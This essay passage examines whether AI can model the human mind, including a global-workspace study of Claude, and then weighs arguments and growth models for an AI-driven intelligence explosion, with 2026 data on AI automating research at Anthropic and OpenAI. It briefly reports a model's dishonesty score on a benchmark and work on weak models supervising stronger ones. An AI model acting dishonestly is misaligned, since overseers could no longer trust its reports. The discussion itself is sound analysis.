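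They support this with a proof about an engineer who has a sample of human behaviour and can use any learning method. She has to find a program that responds to situations as a human might, at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that, given a standard assumption in computer science, no method can do this reliably in a practical amount of time, because the work required grows explosively as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks like human cognition from outside. People who mistake decoys for minds get a distorted and impoverished picture of their own thinking.

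The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, namely that human behaviour could follow any pattern, including ones that are especially hard to learn. Real behaviour presumably has regularities, and a learning method suited to them might succeed where one that must handle every possible pattern would fail. Chalmers's point about evolution also counts against a strong reading of the proof, because a physical process with finite resources did produce human cognition. But evolution took a very long time, and a critic could say that the proof would lead us to expect this.

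The proof is therefore weak evidence against human-level AI. The warning about decoys is stronger because it doesn't depend on the proof. A system could match people at every task and still be a poor model of how they think, just as a calculator is a poor model of how an accountant does arithmetic.

### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published evidence that a machine might share some of the mind's organisation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something like the "global workspace" of neuroscience. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these systems can use it and people can report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

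The team searched for internal states that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the network's activity at one layer affects activity at the last layer, from which the model produces its words. In symbols, it is the average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*, where *h* is the activity at the layer being studied and *h*′ is the activity at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts to separate a general disposition to produce a word from effects specific to one context. They call the resulting set of states the J-space.

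The J-space turned out to do more than support speech. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. Yet it kept writing in Spanish, so its routine processing was unaffected. In another test, they split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically only 6 to 7 per cent of the whole, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

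These experiments test causes, so they avoid the main weakness of brain scores and Centaur. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call such swaps a dream for their field. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they stress that nobody designed the workspace into the model. It emerged in training, presumably because it was useful. They suggest it may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thought.

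If they are right, the finding explains why brains have a workspace at all. Eyes offer a similar case, since octopuses and vertebrates evolved the same solution independently. But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing. People write down the thoughts they can report, so a model trained to continue their writing might copy this organisation from them. To rule that out, researchers would have to find a workspace in systems that learned from something else, such as video or controlling a robot.

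Claude's workspace also differs from the human one in ways that matter for psychology:

- In the brain, signals circulate in loops and can keep a thought active. In Claude, they pass through the layers once for each piece of text, and the model can extend its reasoning only by writing something down and reading it back.
- People hold about three or four items in working memory. The J-space holds around 25 active words at a time, which Dehaene and Naccache think amount to about six coherent ideas.
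- A person forgets what was in the workspace a few seconds ago, whereas Claude can look up its earlier internal states exactly.
- The J-space consists of states tied to words, while people also think in images and movements. This could be a limit of the lens, which finds only concepts that have a one-word name.

The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden switch in which a stimulus either enters the workspace fully or fades away. Gurnee's team added tests for ignition after discussions with the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache. When given ambiguous evidence, Claude represented the ambiguity in its early layers and settled on one interpretation in later ones. This partly matches the prediction, but Dehaene and Naccache consider full ignition still unproven.

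Both sides had an interest in the result. Gurnee's team works for the company that makes Claude, and the researchers say in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the workspace model of Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of their work. They designed the search around one theory, so its success supports that theory but doesn't show that a search based on a rival theory would have failed. Outsiders can check the method on other systems, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It also concludes that the results neither prove nor disprove that Claude has subjective experiences.

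So far, more knowledge has gone from brains to machines than the other way. Neuroscientists had the workspace theory decades before anyone looked for it in Claude. But the workspace found in Claude gives them new questions to ask about brains. Claude has no dedicated workspace neurons. The same units carry both reportable and unreportable information in overlapping patterns, whereas the original theory predicted specialised cells with long connections. Dehaene and Naccache propose looking for overlapping patterns in the prefrontal cortex, where recordings from monkeys have given hints of them, though they still think brains probably evolved specialised cells. If they are wrong about that, research on a language model will have helped correct a theory of the human brain.

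### From a science of mind to altered minds

A better theory of the mind would change civilisation mainly if people used it to alter minds. They could do this in three ways, all of which would add to the world's research capacity. Treating illness would return people to work, enhancing healthy people would make researchers better at their jobs, and emulating brains on computers would let someone copy researchers.

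Examples from medicine suggest that treating a disorder depends only partly on explaining it. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and psychiatrists still do not agree on how it works. Geneticists identified the gene that causes Huntington's disease in 1993, but more than thirty years later doctors have no cure, because knowing the cause does not give them a safe way to change billions of living cells.

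AI already helps with some treatments by predicting brain activity without explaining it. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a brain implant had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. The software learned which patterns of activity went with which sounds. This requires no theory of how the brain produces speech, so the objection that Centaur predicts without explaining hardly matters to the patient. Such devices can restore a lost ability, but to enhance a healthy researcher, engineers would have to know what to add, and a decoder trained on ordinary speech doesn't contain that information.

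Enhancement would also have to be large, or easy to repeat, to produce anything like a feedback loop. A drug that made every researcher 10 per cent more productive would speed up research by about 10 per cent, once. Making research ten times as fast would require 25 such improvements in a row, because 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. If testing each one took five years, that would take 125 years. The 10 per cent and five-year figures are only illustrations, and five years is optimistic for a drug that healthy people would take. No known treatment comes close to improving research ability by 10 per cent.

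Emulation could produce a much faster loop, but it wouldn't require AI to explain the mind either. Chalmers argues that emulation is possible because the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Someone could do this by copying every relevant part without knowing what the parts do together, as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he can't read. A science of mind would help people decide which details to leave out. Because so little of the human brain has been mapped, emulation is not a near-term route to faster technology. If anyone built an emulation, scientists could experiment on it as freely as they now do on Claude, and would probably learn more about the human mind than they could from any language model.

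For now, artificial minds are the easiest for people to alter. Gurnee and colleagues used their workspace findings to design a new training method for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. They trained it to say what it would consider if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst possible. When the researchers removed the ethical concepts that the training had put into its workspace, the score rose to 0.22.

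In this case, a theory about human brains led to a discovery about a machine, which led to a better way of training machines, all within one project. The training made the model more honest, but nobody has shown that it made the model better at research. A similar improvement in research ability would feed directly into step 5, the feedback loop in AI research. An AI company can try another change within weeks, while a neuroscientist who wanted to test one on people would need a safe way to make it, volunteers and several years.

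## How AI could speed up AI research

Step 5 of the argument is the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. Few people doubt that good AI can speed up AI research somewhat. The disagreement is over whether each improvement helps enough with the next one to keep progress accelerating.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers turned Good's short passage about the ultraintelligent machine into an argument with explicit premises. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

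1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. Each of his premises includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks disinclination and deliberate prevention are the most likely defeaters. In his premises, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a transition slow enough for people to get used to it.

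To support the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, whereas ordinary reproduction is not, because parents cannot improve the process to have cleverer children. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

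The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. This reasoning requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent machines always grows in proportion to intelligence. If a gain of 10 per cent led to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

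Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He says a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

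The example is too little evidence for a claim about every future generation. But Chalmers's argument works for any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, so it doesn't depend on intelligence and design ability going together. Programming is a plausible candidate. However, runaway growth in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if it brought other abilities with it, such as skill in biology or engineering, and Chalmers considers that an open question.

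The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build, growth is only exponential. Chalmers gets faster growth by separately assuming that later machines will run on much faster hardware. We need a model of how fast research proceeds to find out whether the loop itself accelerates.

### A model of the loop

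Economists have an equation for the growth of technology that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and several recent writers have applied it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The percentage growth rate of software is then (with ^ marking an exponent):

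(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient is twice as hard to improve by another 1 per cent.

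While humans do the research, software grows at a steady rate only if effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. Software therefore doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and with a new constant *k* the growth rate becomes:

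(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β)

This rate rises with *A*, and progress accelerates, if λ is greater than β, meaning *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is less than 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. With the values swapped, each takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

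| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.5) | λ = β (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 5th doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| 20th doubling | 2 weeks | 12 months | 27 years |
| All 20 doublings together | 6.1 years | 20 years | 164 years |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. The fastest and slowest cases differ by about four months over the first two doublings.

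In this model, better software means more researchers of the same ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) therefore says that the model describes a "labour explosion" and that the explosion of intelligence has yet to be modelled. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make their successors smarter.

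### Why the infinity is not a forecast

When *r* is above 1 and stays constant, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to about 75 months. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would happen to real AI.

The equation leaves out the time it takes to go around the loop. It treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next, but a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he proves that software can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each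 adds a finite amount.

A large training run can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The tenth doubling in the table already takes less time than that. But a single run could deliver more than one doubling, and companies can also improve a model after training without starting again. In a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training. Ord notes that even they don't suggest this could go on indefinitely.

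Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, software improves exponentially while humans do the research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over and shortens the research cycle. Once the cycle is as short as it can get, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as the software approaches a ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of what any mind could do, or a much lower limit set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

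Sceptics therefore make a weak objection when they argue that growth can't become infinite. If software became a thousand times as efficient within a few years, a later levelling off would make little practical difference. Accelerating growth also doesn't show that a process is heading for infinity. If AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if this pattern continued.

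### Estimates of the returns to research

We need data to find out whether *r* is above 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found in 2024 that it might be, but their evidence was imperfect and varied by field, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of *r* that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Acceleration requires *r* to be above 1, and two of the three intervals include lower values, so the estimates support acceleration but don't establish it.

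Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up at the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01). Each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Ord sets 1 as the highest possible value, as do Whitfill and Wu. The value of λ matters because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up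 would take about 23 months instead of 17.

Chan and colleagues list several problems that could shift *r* itself:

- The feedback loop depends on how cheaply companies can run AI researchers, but the estimates measure how cheaply companies can train AI. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar.
- Computing power grew rapidly during the years that the data cover. Some ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help a great deal only when companies train with a lot of it. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may really come from hardware, which would make them too high.
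- Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published in a field. If they draw the boundaries of the field badly, the estimate could be too high or too low.
- Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

Economists have also tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year, and growth under full automation would be far outside that range. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's AI models. They divide the 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate per day by the roughly 500,000 a model produces in a day's worth of research, and allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way.

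Suppose a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones. With 10,000 times the effort and λ = 0.75, the formula implies that progress would immediately become a thousand times as fast. This is hard to believe, partly because the 20 million researchers would have to wait for the results of their experiments.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. If the supply of compute is fixed, adding many AI systems that do research might lead to more carefully chosen experiments and more learned from each one, or the new researchers might just wait for the same machines.

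Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. If the relative price of two inputs changes by 1 per cent, the firm changes the ratio in which it uses them by σ per cent. The table shows why σ matters when the number of researchers grows but compute stays the same. It assumes that researchers and compute start with equal weight.

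| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise, so the loop keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help. When σ is above 1, the condition for continued acceleration is that *r* exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, the researchers' contribution counts only in proportion to their weight. With a weight of one half, the favourable example with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 would fail, because half of 0.75 is less than 0.5.

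Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Over these years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. The size of this response implies a σ of 2.58. If this estimate is right, a company with plenty of AI researchers could manage without much extra compute.

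Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones. Progress then depends on how many of these experiments a company can run. The largest models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even though compute itself got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with more thinking. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

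The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and they include a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news site had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of compute in another way.

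How much AI could speed up AI research depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are always informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests as it could at full size, but adding more AI researchers doesn't raise that number. More efficient software doesn't help either, because it makes the experiments and the large models they have to match more powerful by the same factor.

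AIs doing research would also use hardware that their experiments need, so a company with fixed hardware that runs more of them has less left for everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model, in which about half the runs ended in an explosion, leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its result applies only if AI companies can avoid those shortages.

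Training data could run short as well. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research may suffer less from this than other subjects, because an AI system can try a change to a model, measure the result and learn from it.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Thorstad thinks that advocates of the singularity underestimate how much research slows down as it advances. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years,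 but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold.

Nick Bostrom's model of an AI takeoff assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom supposes that optimization power rises in proportion to the system's own intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance were constant, intelligence would grow exponentially. But Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, so a system twice as intelligent needs only half the effort for the next unit. Growth in the model is then hyperbolic, and intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months.

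In the growth model, this means λ = 1 and β = 0, so each further 1 per cent gain is no harder than the last. Bostrom's evidence is Moore's law and progress in software, and he assumes that these gains took roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort put into improving chips rose eighteenfold, and that doubling a computer's hardware does not double its intelligence. History therefore does not support Bostrom's figure of 18 months.

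But the figures for chips don't show that a feedback loop would die out. In those 43 years, chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the growth equation, that would make *r* about 5. If better chips had automatically increased research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find. This calculation is rough, partly because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people and which AI could not multiply so easily. Still, it shows that Thorstad's conclusion follows only if research productivity falls faster than AI adds to the research effort.

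Thorstad also argues that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. That is true, but research effort compounds too. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, twenty doublings make software about a thousand times harder to improve. Meanwhile, the growing number of AI researchers would on its own multiply the rate of progress by about 33,000, so progress ends up 32 times as fast as at the start.

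In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass humans in 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that their intelligence will run away. He points out that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system could improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. This claim is stronger than saying that *r* is below 1, because the growth equation would still allow unlimited progress at a falling speed. Walsh bases it on the history of AI, in which systems tend to make quick gains and then stall. Individual methods do often behave like this, but researchers have so far kept the field moving by replacing them.

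### Slow tasks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI makes nine tenths of the work almost instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad, who takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, concludes that a single persistent bottleneck would slow down self-improvement. He is right, but a tenfold speed-up is roughly what AI Impacts asked researchers about. The slow part would have to make up more than a tenth of the work to rule out even a brief intelligence explosion.

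The human share of the work could also shrink. Tadepalli separates gains in efficiency, which let AI do the same tasks with less compute, from gains in capability, which let it take over tasks that only humans could do before. Only gains in capability can remove a bottleneck in human work. If the human share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup would rise from ten times to a hundred. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

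Physical limits are another reason for doubt. Thorstad notes that chipmakers are increasingly constrained by heat, the high cost of new factories and the size of atoms, and he expects any path to better AI to meet similar obstacles. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees that humans need not be near the limit, but sees just as little reason to think the limit is far above them.

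The model holds hardware fixed, so a feedback loop in software doesn't need better chips, but it does need software that can still improve a lot. Thorstad also doubts that it can, since computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. If training efficiency really doubles every 4.5 months, however, they haven't run out of improvements yet.

### Doing a task and improving the method

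Walsh argues that advocates of the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. When he wrote, deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but all the improvements to deep learning itself had come from human researchers.

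This was a good argument about systems that recognised speech, but it is weaker against systems that write software, since AI is software. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system based on language models, which found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. The gain is very small, but AI did improve the process that produces AI. By 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

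Walsh also uses Vinge's example of a dog to argue that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Advocates can accept this because the growth model starts from AI that can already do the research. Walsh's point therefore counts against step 4 of the argument but doesn't affect step 5.

Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point when it is only one part of a scale that starts with cockroaches. Chalmers agrees that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level. The human level matters in practice because humans do the research now. Machines add little to the total effort until they can do a good part of what human researchers do.

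Finally, Walsh points out that some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponentially improving computers could not keep up. He concedes that this mostly applies to the worst cases, and that AI usually relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without solving such problems exactly, so AIs doing the same research would probably not need to solve them either.

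### Measuring the gains

Thorstad points to the physical limits of hardware, but he also argues that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. In each case, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

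The scale explains part of this. Ord points out that the Elo ratings of chess and Go players are logarithmic. Each step up in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This reply doesn't apply to weather forecasts, and a better chess program might still be no use in AI research. But since the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, a straight line on a chart is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion.

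The growth model avoids this problem by measuring efficiency, since doubling software's efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run, however intelligence is measured. But this measure leaves out quality. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. In that case, making AI smarter would speed up research more than the model predicts, and making it more efficient might speed it up less.

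Thorstad's most general objection is that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. But growth has accelerated before. Ord mentions the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rates of the population and the economy had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people. More people came up with more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. This precedent also supports Thorstad's argument, because he uses population growth as an example of a steep curve that later flattens.

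Larger claims need more evidence. Thorstad is right to be sceptical of Bostrom's 18 months to infinity. The claim that AI research might become ten times as fast for a year or two is much smaller, and the estimates of *r*, though weak, give it some support. Better data could test it. Chan and colleagues want to know how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but much of the evidence they need exists only inside the companies.

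## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Some of that evidence became public in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their researchers use AI. The figures cover four quantities that people often treat as one: the share of the work that AI does, the speed of single tasks, the pace of research as a whole, and whether that pace is rising.

Even when AI writes most of the code, research can speed up much less than coding does. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with three spent writing code and seven spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. AI then writes 90 per cent of the code, but the researchers still have to give it instructions and check its work, so coding takes one week instead of three. Coding is now three times as fast, but the project still takes eight weeks, so research is only 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding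 took no time, the project would take seven weeks, and research would be 1.43 times as fast.

The example also doesn't show whether research is accelerating. If the next two projects each take eight weeks, AI has raised the pace once but isn't continuing to raise it. In a feedback loop, successive projects that delivered equal improvements would take less and less time, for example eight weeks, then six, then four and a half.

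### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. The 2026 figure counts the lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools produce some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

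Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers other research work as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

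Part of the steep rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may come from the rating scale. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up at once. A researcher who now gives one instruction instead of three has moved up a level but may not have saved much time. Anthropic made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, with the help of its own models.

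In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the researchers worked. However, nobody knows how much an hour of an agent's time is worth, because an agent might do a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on an idea that fails.

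The same data show where people are still needed. High-level planning makes up only a very small part of what OpenAI's agents produce. And among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to intervene at least once. An agent that needs this much help can still save hours, but the researcher cannot hand over the task and forget about it. The futurist Ramez Naam infers from OpenAI's data that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, according to the economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

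Both companies report on themselves and sell the models they are measuring. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is too poor to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures on AI's share of the work still make it hard to argue that AI plays only a minor part in building AI, but they don't show how much it speeds up that work.

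### How fast single tasks go

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

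Anthropic warns that this result doesn't measure how much faster real training has become, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains large models, so it presumably has less waste left to remove. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

Claude has also worked on a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents spent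 ten times as many hours on the problem.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Agents can try one idea after another and keep whatever raises a fixed score, but most research has no such score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can carry out research without producing results that experts accept.

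Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. From records of its researchers working with Claude, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

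At these moments the researcher had chosen badly, so the choice was easy to improve on. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model like this could be a valuable adviser to a researcher who is stuck, but if it made all the decisions, it would also replace many good ones with worse ones.

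### Trials with software developers

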